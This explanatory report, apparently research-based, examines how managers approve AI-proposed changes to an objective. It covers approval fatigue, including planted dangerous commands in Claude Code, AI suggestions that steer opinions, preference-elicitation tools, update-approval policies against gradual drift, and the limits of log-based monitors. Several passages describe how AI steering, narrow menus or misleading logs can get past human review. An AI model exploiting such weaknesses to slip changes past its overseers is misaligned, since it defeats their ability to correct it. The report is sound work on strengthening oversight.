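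Summaries have a similar effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary. Some of these texts had been edited to be more positive or negative. The summary moved opinions more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had much the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. The purchases were hypothetical, but a manager faces a similar choice of whether to read the case files or the software's account of them first.

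### What approval rates show

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

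Officials can agree with a system just as often. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Only about 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't establish that officials agreed too often, because the 18% covers only high-risk ratings and officials may have had good reason to agree with the others.

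A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and reviewers never reject a safe one. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request approves 99% of all requests, and one who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. The two rates are almost the same, although the second reviewer approves 86.4% of the dangerous requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

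Telling the two reviewers apart requires planting requests that deserve rejection. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task, replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

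This is much better evidence of careless review than the 97%, but it has limits. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with the automated check.

The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A proposal to change an objective is more like a plan than a single command, since it comes less often, takes longer to read and affects more of what follows, so the manager may review it more carefully. But a high rejection rate doesn't mean that users reject the right plans, and nobody tested this by inserting plans known to be bad.

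Many requests also never reach a person, so approval rates don't count them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem gets worse over time, because people who rely on AI agents lose practice in the skills they need to supervise them. Their position paper draws mostly on research into earlier kinds of automation, and there is still little direct evidence about agents. But it is easy to see how this could happen to a manager who no longer decides any files personally.

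### Suggestions that change opinions

Suggestions can affect how people read mammograms and tissue samples, where there is a right answer. They can also affect people's values, which partly determine how to weigh delay against the risk of error.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public issues with an AI writing assistant whose suggested sentence completions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The shift appeared even in people who did not accept the suggested text.

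Most participants were unaware of the bias. Warning people before the task did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling them about the bias afterwards. A notice on the agency's report saying that the software favours low weights might therefore do little good. An approval form would especially resemble the experiment if the software drafted the manager's reasons.

An AI's advice can keep influencing people after they stop receiving it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had done a simulated diagnosis task with a biased AI kept making the AI's errors after it stopped helping them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when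 it agreed, and working with a biased AI increased their own bias. A manager who has approved several of an AI's proposals might likewise judge the next proposal with the AI's bias, even if it came from someone else.

Other studies found no such influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, most of whom had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Their choices could cost them money, unlike answers to an attitude survey. But with groups of about 150, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

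Evidence from real medical practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is stronger evidence against wholesale copying than against occasional copying. Together, the studies suggest that influence is far from automatic. It is probably greatest when people have no settled view and little else to go on, as may well be true of a manager choosing a weight.

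### When advice makes people better judges

An approver who changes their mind after reading a proposal may simply have learned something. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors a set of difficult cases based on real patients. One group scored 75% using conventional resources and 82% after consulting an AI for a second opinion. Another group, which saw the AI's opinion first, scored 85%. On final diagnoses and next steps, the second opinion raised the doctors' scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

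The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's view first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. That fits the results of Agudo and colleagues, because early advice helps when the adviser is usually right. The AI alone scored 87%, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on it. An agency has a different reason to involve its manager, who has the authority to choose the objective even if the software forecasts better.

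Access to a good adviser isn't enough on its own to improve decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier randomised trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group. In response, Everett and colleagues designed a system in which the doctor and the AI each assess the case, and the AI then sets out where they agree and disagree and comments on both views. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the benefits of AI seem larger when doctors have had training in it or use it in a collaborative procedure.

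Even so, the AI's second opinion in Everett and colleagues' trial may not have been independent. The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest those answers influenced it anyway. A manager who enters a preferred weight of 0.5 and then asks for an analysis may likewise get one that leans towards 0.5, and mistake it for independent confirmation.

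How reliable the advice has to be depends on how well people resist its mistakes. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is right, and let A, B and U be people's accuracy with right advice, with wrong advice and with none. Advice improves their average accuracy if

p > (U − B) / (A − B)

Suppose the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would have been right 70% of the time alone. To do as well with advice, the inexperienced readers would have needed it to be right at least 84% of the time, and the very experienced readers at least 67%. The suggestions after the first ten were right 70% of the time, so on this assumption they would have made the very experienced readers slightly more accurate and the inexperienced readers less accurate.

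The agency can apply this test only to the factual part of a proposal. If the software predicts that a weight of 0.4 will halve the number of overturned decisions and add three weeks to the average wait, the agency can compare that prediction with what happens, and enough of these comparisons will give it an estimate of p. The software may also recommend 0.4 because fewer errors are worth three more weeks of waiting. No later observation can show whether that judgment is right, so a good record of predictions gives the manager no reason to defer to the software on it.

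## Helping the approver compare goals

The manager still has to decide whether fewer errors are worth three more weeks of waiting. Accurate predictions help only if the manager can see what the new objective would change, and for whom.

### What a comparison should show

A proposal should begin with the exact difference between the current objective and the new one. For the agency, this means listing the old and new weight and wording of every criterion, because a definition can change while its weight stays the same. The evidence for each change should appear next to it.

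The manager also needs predicted results under both objectives. Scores are no use for this, since each plan scores best under the weight that produced it, but the manager can compare weeks of waiting and numbers of wrong decisions. Suppose the agency decides 1,200 files a month and the proposed weight would add three weeks to every wait:

| | Routine files | Complex files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
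| Files per month | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions, present weight | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions, proposed weight | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Extra weeks of waiting, all claimants together | 3,000 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Extra weeks of waiting per error avoided | 300 | 20 | 90 |

The last column makes the proposal look like a single trade of 90 weeks of waiting for each error avoided. The other columns show that claimants with routine files would do most of the waiting and get a quarter of the benefit. A manager who sees this can ask for a new weight on complex files only, an option that isn't apparent from the totals.

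Each prediction needs a range. If the 10 errors avoided on routine files could plausibly be zero, there is little reason to make those claimants wait.

Finally, the manager needs to be able to reverse the change. The agency should keep the old weight available and decide beforehand which results would lead it to restore that weight. Because restoring the old weight doesn't correct decisions already made under the new one, the agency should also record which weight it used for each file so it can find and reopen the affected cases.

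### Stating limits and seeing what is possible

A fixed comparison covers only the objectives that somebody chose to include. Interactive multi-objective optimisation lets the decision maker explore further. They state an acceptable level for each objective, the software finds the best attainable plans, and they revise the levels after seeing the trade-offs. The manager might ask for an average wait of eight weeks and an error rate of 5%, learn that the agency can achieve either but not both, and decide which to relax.

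A target lowered in this way is based on evidence about what is attainable, unlike the eroding targets described earlier, but that evidence is only as reliable as the software's model of the office.

*An interactive optimization framework for incorporating a broader range of human feedback* (Jayarathne, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles for the person. An "adjuster" changes the numbers in a model, such as weights or limits, while an "enricher" changes its structure by adding or removing aims and constraints. Most existing methods allow only adjusting, and those that allow enriching usually require the person to edit the mathematics.

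Jayarathne and colleagues' framework asks questions in ordinary terms and translates the answers into changes to the model. In each round, the person sees the recommended solution and its expected performance on every aim, with a confidence interval for each. The software chooses some questions by calculating how much the best score would improve if each limit were slightly looser. If a looser deadline would help the agency far more than extra staff, the software would ask whether the deadline is fixed. In computational experiments on choosing suppliers, the framework approached a known correct solution faster, but this is weak evidence of how well a manager would judge a solution that nobody knows to be correct.

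### Targets and limits in Active-MoSH

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed method, Active-MoSH. The person gives each aim a soft bound, which is a target, and a hard bound, which is a limit that no plan may break. The paper's main example is brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a source of radiation in or near a tumour. A clinician might want the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour and reject any plan that covers less than 90%, while also limiting the dose to the bladder.

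The system converts each result into a utility, a number that measures how well the result meets the bounds. Utility is 0 at the hard bound and 1 at the soft bound. Beyond the soft bound, it rises at a quarter of the rate between the two bounds, and then stops rising. In the example, 92.5% coverage has a utility of 0.5, 95% has 1 and 97.5% has 1.125. Exceeding the soft bound therefore adds little utility, which discourages plans that do extremely well on one aim and barely pass on another.

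The system doesn't know how much the person cares about each aim, so it keeps a range of possible preferences and narrows it over several rounds:

1. It shows the person a few plans.
2. The person moves one bound.
3. It infers a ranking of those plans, with the ones closest to the new bound first.
4. It gives more probability to preferences that would make this ranking likely, and chooses new plans to show.

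Step 4 treats a ranking as a series of choices. If s is a plan's overall score under some set of preferences, the probability that the plan comes first is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) for all the plans on display. The same rule then picks second place from the remaining plans. If three plans score 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is about 32%. If preferences score all three equally, the probability is about 17%, so observing that order favours the unequal scores by almost two to one.

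Step 3 may infer more than the manager's actions justify. If a manager relaxes a limit out of curiosity, the system treats this as interest in plans near the new limit. If the manager changes nothing, the system becomes more certain of its current estimate, whether the manager has checked every plan and agrees or is just too tired to move a slider.

Active-MoSH guards against narrow menus by choosing a small set of plans in which, for each of the manager's likely preferences, at least one plan comes close to the best available. A menu of weights at 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07 would do badly by this standard unless the software had already assigned a high probability to the manager wanting very little speed.

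A second component, T-MoSH, loosens one hard bound slightly and searches for plans that improve another aim. For the agency, it might find that allowing a 13-week wait instead of 12 would prevent many more errors. The manager can still refuse, but now knows that keeping the 12-week limit would mean more errors.

### Evidence from users of Active-MoSH

Chen and colleagues first tested the method with simulated decision makers. In the brachytherapy test, which used one past case, a script that knew the ideal plan replaced the clinician. Active-MoSH generally came closer to the ideal than methods in which people rank plans or compare pairs. To simulate T-MoSH, the researchers assumed that a helpful suggestion would make the decision maker more confident and increase the next adjustment by 5%, so the simulation can't show whether real people would respond that way.

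They then asked 21 online workers to choose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. Each worker tried four ways of giving feedback. By the second round, workers using Active-MoSH with T-MoSH had seen images closer to the intended balance than when they compared pairs or ranked every image, though both differences were of borderline statistical significance. The workers rated Active-MoSH with T-MoSH as more expressive but more tiring, at 3.75 out of 5 for mental effort compared with 2.25 to 3 for the other methods.

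The evidence on trust is mixed. In a survey, the workers rated Active-MoSH as more trustworthy than the alternatives. But when the researchers measured how soon people stopped searching after a good image appeared, Active-MoSH had no significant advantage. With 21 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Stopping early is also an ambiguous sign of trust, because people stop when they are bored as well as when they are confident.

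### Working out what one wants

Sliders help a manager who knows which aims matter and only has to balance them. But people facing an unfamiliar question often form their preferences as they think about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that supports this process through conversation.

In the main study, people defined "respectful" behaviour for a simulated farm worker. The worker moves around a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and earns rewards for picking apples. The system groups recorded episodes by similarity and shows a typical one from each group. The person explains whether the behaviour is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson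 and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same research, gives the example of someone who objects when the worker leaves its own orchard. The system might suggest also considering whether the worker picks up rubbish or takes other people's apples. If the suggestions change the person's view, the person can explain the episodes again.

Next, the system asks about the episode it finds hardest to classify. It measures uncertainty as

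U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where p is the probability that a language model gives each label. An episode with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02.

The whole conversation then becomes part of the instructions for a language model that labels new episodes. This serves as the person's reward model, expressed in their own examples and reasons rather than numerical weights. A manager could reread the conversation and still not know how the model will apply it.

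Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them to check the reward model's predictions. For the 21 people in the farm study, accuracy was 68% with the reflective exchange and 59% without it, where guessing would give 50%. For nine people who judged dilemmas faced by a self-driving car, accuracy was 65% with it and 53% without it. Part of the gain may come from giving the model more text about each person. In the car study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79% accuracy, higher than the reward model with the reflective exchange.

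The farm study also showed that people can mean different things by the same word. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people relied on the same set. A single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. If the agency's managers all approve "more thorough decisions", they may be approving several different objectives.

### Can questions steer?

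In interviews, participants told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. Some considered features they had not thought of, and others narrowed their definitions. One person kept their original view. The researchers regard the changes as a benefit of reflection, and often they probably were. Someone who had forgotten about theft, for example, may be glad of the reminder.

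The accuracy test can't distinguish a system that reminds people of what they already value from one that changes their values to match its own guesses. Participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so if the system had talked them into a new definition, their labels would have reflected it and the reward model would have looked accurate.

Questions can steer the manager even when each is reasonable. "Have you considered what a long wait does to a family without income?" pushes the manager towards speed, while "Have you considered what a wrongful refusal does?" pushes towards care. A system that asks only one of these influences the choice without saying anything false. The experiments on biased writing assistants suggest that a warning might not remove that influence.

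An experiment could measure how much the suggestions steer people. Participants would label some scenarios, be randomly assigned to different lists of suggestions, and label the scenarios again after the conversation. If the groups' labels moved apart, the difference between the lists would be the cause. Researchers could then show each group the other list and ask again. If the groups' views converged, they were probably incomplete before. If they stayed apart, the order of the questions had a lasting effect, and the manager's approval may depend on which question came first.

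An easier precaution for an agency is to have someone other than the proposer write some of the questions and the strongest argument for keeping the current weight.

### Exploring a goal without adopting it

A manager who is still forming a view needs a way to try out an objective without putting it into effect. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a design pattern for this called "branch and compare goals". The software copies the current authorised goal into several branches and gives each one different priorities. Simulations or prototypes show what would follow from each branch, and people record their reasons for preferring one. The live system keeps its old goal until the person or body with authority approves a new one. Participants may also reject every branch.

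The pattern prevents a casual remark from changing a live objective. If the manager tells the software, "I suppose we could wait a bit longer," a branch can show the consequences while staff continue to work under the old weight. The branch's actions must be kept separate as well as its settings, so that a trial doesn't send real refusal letters. Zhu and colleagues note that LangGraph, a programming tool, can restart an AI agent from a saved state and take a different path, but that the restarted agent may repeat actions outside the program.

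They acknowledge that comparing branches takes time, delays useful changes and can restrict people's thinking to the options shown. They accept that immediate adaptation may be better for minor changes that are easy to reverse.

Zhu and colleagues tested the pattern only by reasoning through hypothetical cases. In one, a community compares a plan that maximises energy output with one that preserves more land, using the same forecasts for both. They judged their own design and acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. They suggest a good test for future users, who would have to explain the trade-off in an unfamiliar plan and fairly describe a reason for choosing differently. Someone could pass without agreeing with the plan the community adopts.

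### Simulating a plan before approval

The system Ko and Lin built for sorting surgical instruments implements part of this process. It tests plans in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the production lines. The operator's summary first shows whether the evidence is complete and whether the plan meets every mandatory limit, then gives results such as output and placement errors. This order makes it harder for an impressive output figure to distract from a broken limit.

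The system met expectations in 18 of 28 test cases. In two of the failures, the simulation evidence was incomplete and the system rightly withheld a recommendation, although it never finished the check. The misread request about scissors is more worrying. The simulation tested the priority rule that the system had written by mistake and found no departures from it, which would have reassured an approver who saw only that result. The summary should therefore show the operator's original words next to the rule that the simulation tested.

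The researchers acted as the operators. All four cases that reached the final human review passed, but they came from only three simulation runs. The experiment tested whether the workflow handled requests correctly, not whether ordinary operators would make better decisions with it.

### Replaying the past at Meta

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that Meta regularly uses to investigate failures in its computer infrastructure. The system uses written diagnostic procedures called skills. After engineers establish what went wrong, it compares its investigation with their findings, looks for recurring mistakes and proposes the smallest change that might fix them.

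Each proposed change is then tested by replaying past incidents. The old and new versions of the procedure receive the same saved information, without the conclusions that engineers reached later. If the new version passes, the procedure's owner sees the exact edit, the cases that prompted it and the replay results, including any that got worse. The owner can approve, revise or reject the change, and Meta can reverse it after release.

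Over more than 100 cycles, Diviner proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. Among skills that Meta updated and re-evaluated, measured quality rose by 20–40%. Ghosh and colleagues caution that few incidents have occurred since the changes and that the mix of incidents may have differed. They conclude that the process works for producing reviewed updates, but do not claim to have shown that those updates improve later investigations.

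Diviner revises its operating knowledge but not its ultimate goals. For example, it may learn to check an upstream service earlier, but its aim is still to find the cause of a failure and help engineers restore service. It comes closest to changing an objective when experts revise the rubric used to score its investigations, because that changes what counts as a good investigation.

The benefits agency could run a similar replay by having caseworkers decide a sample of last year's files again, with the extra checking time that a new weight would allow. The manager could then see which decisions changed. This wouldn't reproduce a growing queue or claimants who give up waiting, just as Diviner's replay can't reproduce the timing and access limits of live systems. It also couldn't settle how many weeks of delay a correct decision is worth.

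### Better results or better approvals?

These projects mostly tested whether a system found good plans, predicted people's answers or handled requests correctly:

| Design | Who made the choices in the tests | What the tests examined |
|---|---|---|
| Active-MoSH | Scripts and 21 online workers | Closeness to an intended trade-off, effort and trust |
| Reflective dialogue | 30 participants | Predictions of each person's later labels |
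| Branch and compare | Nobody, as the cases were hypothetical | Whether the design assigned the necessary responsibilities |
| Digital-twin review | The researchers | Handling of 28 fixed cases |
| Diviner | Procedure owners at Meta | Quality of investigations and acceptance of updates |

None of these studies measured how often an approver accepts a bad revision or rejects a good one. Diviner comes closest, because the owners were making real decisions about their own procedures. But its 90% acceptance rate covers only proposals that had already passed the automatic checks, and like any approval rate, it doesn't show how carefully the owners reviewed them.

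An agency could test whether managers notice flaws by planting flawed proposals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. A proposal might leave out a group of claimants or include a rule that doesn't match the manager's request. Choices about values need a different test because they have no known correct answer. After a manager approves a weight, somebody could present the same facts in a different order, add the strongest omitted objection and ask whether the manager still wants that weight.

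## How acceptable revisions add up to drift

A manager can review every proposal carefully, approve each one for a good reason, and still end up with an objective they would have rejected if someone had proposed it all at once.

Suppose the agency scores speed and thoroughness out of 100 and starts at 80 on both. The manager adopts a sensible-looking rule that a revision may lower thoroughness by up to one point if it raises speed a little. Ten revisions follow, each lowering thoroughness by exactly one point. If the manager compares each with the version then in use, all ten pass and thoroughness falls to 70. If the manager compares each with the original, the first passes and thoroughness falls to 79. The second would bring it to 78, two points below the original, so the manager refuses it and thoroughness stays at 79.

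In that example the agency at least gets some speed in return. But suppose the rule treats the two measures alike, so that a revision may cost up to one point on either if it gains something on the other. The software alternates between revisions that trade a point of thoroughness for half a point of speed and revisions that do the reverse:

| | Thoroughness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 |
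| After 1 revision | 79 | 80.5 |
| After 2 revisions | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| After 10 revisions | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Every revision passes against the one before it, yet the agency ends up worse on both measures. Each revision only has to be "no more than one point worse" than the previous one, so the losses can add up. If B is one point below A and C is one point below B, then C is two points below A.

A margin of zero would prevent this, but it would also block every change in the weight given to different goals. For example, moving staff time from speed to thoroughness always reduces speed somewhat.

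### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians who study drug trials call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the standard of treatment can decline a little with every approval. Software is more prone to this decline than drugs are because developers can update it quickly and cheaply.

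Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what would happen if a fixed procedure approved updates to diagnostic software automatically. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Let m(f) be the score of version f on one of these measures and ε the margin. An update from f to f′ is acceptable if

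m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one.

In the simulations, the margin was five percentage points on both measures.

Two simple policies apply this rule. Baseline compares each proposal with the first approved version, and Reset compares it with the current version. Both use a statistical test with a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable update, and this risk accumulates too. If a developer submits 20 unacceptable updates and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

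Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Their first error rate, the bad approval count (BAC), is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window, set at 15 rounds in the simulations. Their second, the bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR), allows more mistakes when the software has been improving. A benchmark is an approved version that has tested better than the previous benchmark, with no loss on any measure. One ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the other does the same for false benchmarks. If the ratios divided by the number of approvals instead, a developer could easily exploit them by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

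To control the first error rate, the BAC policy tests each proposal against every previously approved version, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. It also has an error budget of 0.2 for the window. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, the budget allows each one a risk of about 1.3% instead of 5%. The BABR policy works similarly, but new benchmarks enlarge its budget, and two of them can raise it to 0.6. All the tests use data collected after the developer proposed the update, because the developer may have trained on earlier data.

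### Bad and beneficial approvals

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, every proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated, as in the agency's table. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. In a third, every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures.

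| Proposals | Policy | Versions approved, including the first | Bad approvals in the worst window | Specificity, first to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly worsening | Reset | 9.86 | 1.18 | 78.7% to 71.9% |
| | Baseline | 2.22 | 0.06 | 78.7% to 77.8% |
| | BAC | 1.96 | 0 | 78.7% to 78.1% |
| Rising and falling | Reset | 3.74 | 0.02 | 69.7% to 80.1% |
| | Baseline | 43.36 | 6.30 | 69.7% to 74.9% |
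| | BAC | 2.94 | 0 | 69.7% to 79.9% |
| Much better | Reset | 4.42 | 0 | 68.1% to 80.2% |
| | Baseline | 17.16 | 0 | 68.1% to 80.3% |
| | BAC | 3.98 | 0 | 68.1% to 80.1% |

Reset failed as expected when proposals slowly worsened, and sensitivity fell by about as much as specificity. But comparing proposals with the original also has a weakness. When proposals rose and fell in quality, the original was so poor that almost any proposal passed, and Baseline let the software lose much of what it had gained. For example, if the agency raised its thoroughness from 80 to 90, a manager who looked only at the original score would allow it to fall back to 79.

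The BAC policy avoids both failures because it compares each proposal with the whole series of approved versions. BABR gave almost the same results in all three simulations. However, BAC delays improvements. When proposals were much better, all three policies in the table finished with a specificity of about 80%, but the average over the whole period was 75.3% under BAC, 77.0% under Reset and 77.8% under Baseline. In a further simulation, where a developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, the averages were 85.8%, 87.9% and 88.4% respectively.

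These simulations assumed that the patients stayed much the same. In another test, proposals were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The BAC policy approved some at those times, and final specificity was 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for software that never changed. In the journal version of the study (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore recommend checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably stable before relying on the policy. They add that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up many improvements, and suggest a comprehensive review by human experts every couple of years.

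### Approving updates when conditions change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, developed a method that assumes only that conditions change by a limited amount from one period to the next. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to nearly automatic, and gives more weight to those that have been working.

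After each round, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), then rescales the weights so they add up to one. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets how quickly the weights change. With λ at 1.6, about the average in the simulations, two equally weighted strategies with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 would have weights of 58% and 42% after one round.

The software can also abstain and refer a case to a human expert, for a fixed penalty. This option lets Feng prove that, with suitable settings, the expected average loss will not exceed the penalty plus a chosen margin. In the simulations the margin was 60% of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 would cap the expected average loss at 0.16.

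The best fixed strategy varied across four simulated settings, but a version of the method with 12 strategies always did at least as well as the best of the four fixed ones. Feng also tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records from more than 40,000 patients, where the task was to predict deaths in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the new method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update gave a slightly lower loss, 0.075, but nobody could have known beforehand that this would be safe.

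A benefits agency could not adopt the method unchanged, because it tracks a single measure of loss and the agency has at least two. The method also requires the correct answer to each case afterwards. However, the records show that keeping the first version forever also has risks.

### When the revision changes the yardstick

Changing an AI's objective differs from a medical update because a new objective can change what counts as a good result. In the medical case, whether a patient has the disease doesn't depend on what the diagnostic software is rewarded for finding.

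Part of this problem already exists in medicine, where the test data change along with the software. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives the example of an updated model that scores 0.8 on new data after its predecessor scored 0.6 on old data. If the predecessor would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, the update achieved nothing. The researchers therefore measure "learning" as the difference between the two versions' scores on the same current data. "Potential" is how much the old version's score drops when the data change, and "retention" is how well the new version does on earlier data.

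The agency needs a similar comparison when a definition changes. In the earlier example, where a completed checklist replaces a second reading as the test of thoroughness, the results might be:

| | Files with a second reading | Files with a completed checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 80% | 70% |
| New plan | 60% | 95% |

A reported rise in thoroughness from 80% to 95% compares the old plan under the old definition with the new plan under the new one. Going back to the original doesn't help if the only record of it is the 80% score. With the full table, the manager can see that the agency would gain 25 points on checklists and lose 20 on second readings.

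There must therefore be some measures that the proposer cannot change. The independent re-marking described earlier would work, as long as only the manager can change the definitions it uses. The definitions should stay fixed, but the files should be new each time, because software repeatedly revised using results from one test set can end up fitted to that set. New samples cost money, and researchers on an FDA project are looking for ways to approve a series of modifications while reusing one benchmark dataset.

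The person judging the revisions can also change. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He might accept five pills, give the money to charity and plan to stop there. But when he decides whether to take a sixth, he is already 5% less reluctant to murder and is comfortable with losing another 5% of his reluctance. The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before taking the first pill.

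A manager who thinks 0.4 is the right weight on speed might similarly tolerate 0.45, get used to it, and then tolerate 0.5. This resembles the eroding targets described earlier, except that the manager's values change along with the target. The manager can also change their mind because they have learned something, so it would help to ask a second person, who has not worked under the intermediate weights, to compare the latest version with the original.

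Restoring the old objective may not undo the damage. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers made an edit to AI agents that keep a memory and can modify themselves, let the agents build up memories under it, and then reversed it. On a scale where 0 means a full return to the original behaviour and 1 means no return, agents based on two language models scored 0.78 and 0.80. The experiments were small, with 30 measurements per model, but they suggest that an agency should check whether its software's old behaviour has actually returned after a reversal.

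### Why an internal record may not be enough

An agency might hope to automate the search for drift by having another program read the system's logs. Li and colleagues' central argument in *The Ineliminable Anchor* is about the limits of such a program. They use "anchor" to mean a point where reference information or human judgment enters from outside the system.

Suppose two offices use the same software, and both have logs that show a completed second reading for every file. A caseworker read the files in one office, but staff in the other ticked the box without reading anything. If the logs are otherwise identical, a monitor that uses only the logs must assess both offices the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all use the same logs.

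This proof is hard to dispute, but it applies only where such pairs of cases can occur. Li and colleagues say designers have to establish this for each system. Their example is a coding agent that is supposed to update one service and reaches it through an alias. If the alias points to a different service, the agent's record looks the same as if it pointed to the right one. Authenticated evidence of the service's identity would remove the ambiguity, and the system could then automate the check.

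The result also allows for monitors that are usually right. If staff read 99% of the files marked as read, a program that relies on the logs will be wrong about only 1% of them. Other programs check for changes in behaviour. *SAHOO* (2026) compares a self-improving system's responses with a fixed baseline, partly through features such as length and number of lines. A decision letter that grew from 200 to 300 words would score 0.5 for change in length. That might be a good reason for someone to check the letters, though the system could start refusing different claimants without changing the letters' layout at all.

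Li and colleagues also argue that complete certification in advance is impossible. A system could run some other program step by step and switch to a new goal if that program ever stops. Knowing whether the system will keep its goal forever would require knowing whether the program ever stops, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. The result covers unlimited running time and a very broad class of systems, so it doesn't prevent an agency from testing what its software will do over the next month. It does support checking during operation instead of relying on a single certificate at the start.

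Li and colleagues' framework treats each authorised revision as a new reference and measures later drift from there. Ten approved losses of one point therefore count as no drift. This definition correctly reflects what the manager authorised, but like the Reset policy, it misses the accumulated loss, so an agency that uses it also needs a record of the total change.

### How often to check

Li and colleagues offer a formula for how much a system may do between checkpoints. Suppose each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, provided that everything before it was correct. The probability that L units in a row are all correct is then at least p^L. If this has to be at least t, the longest permitted stretch is

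L* = floor(ln t / ln p)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so L* is 13. As a check, 0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.513, and to the power of 14 it is 0.488.

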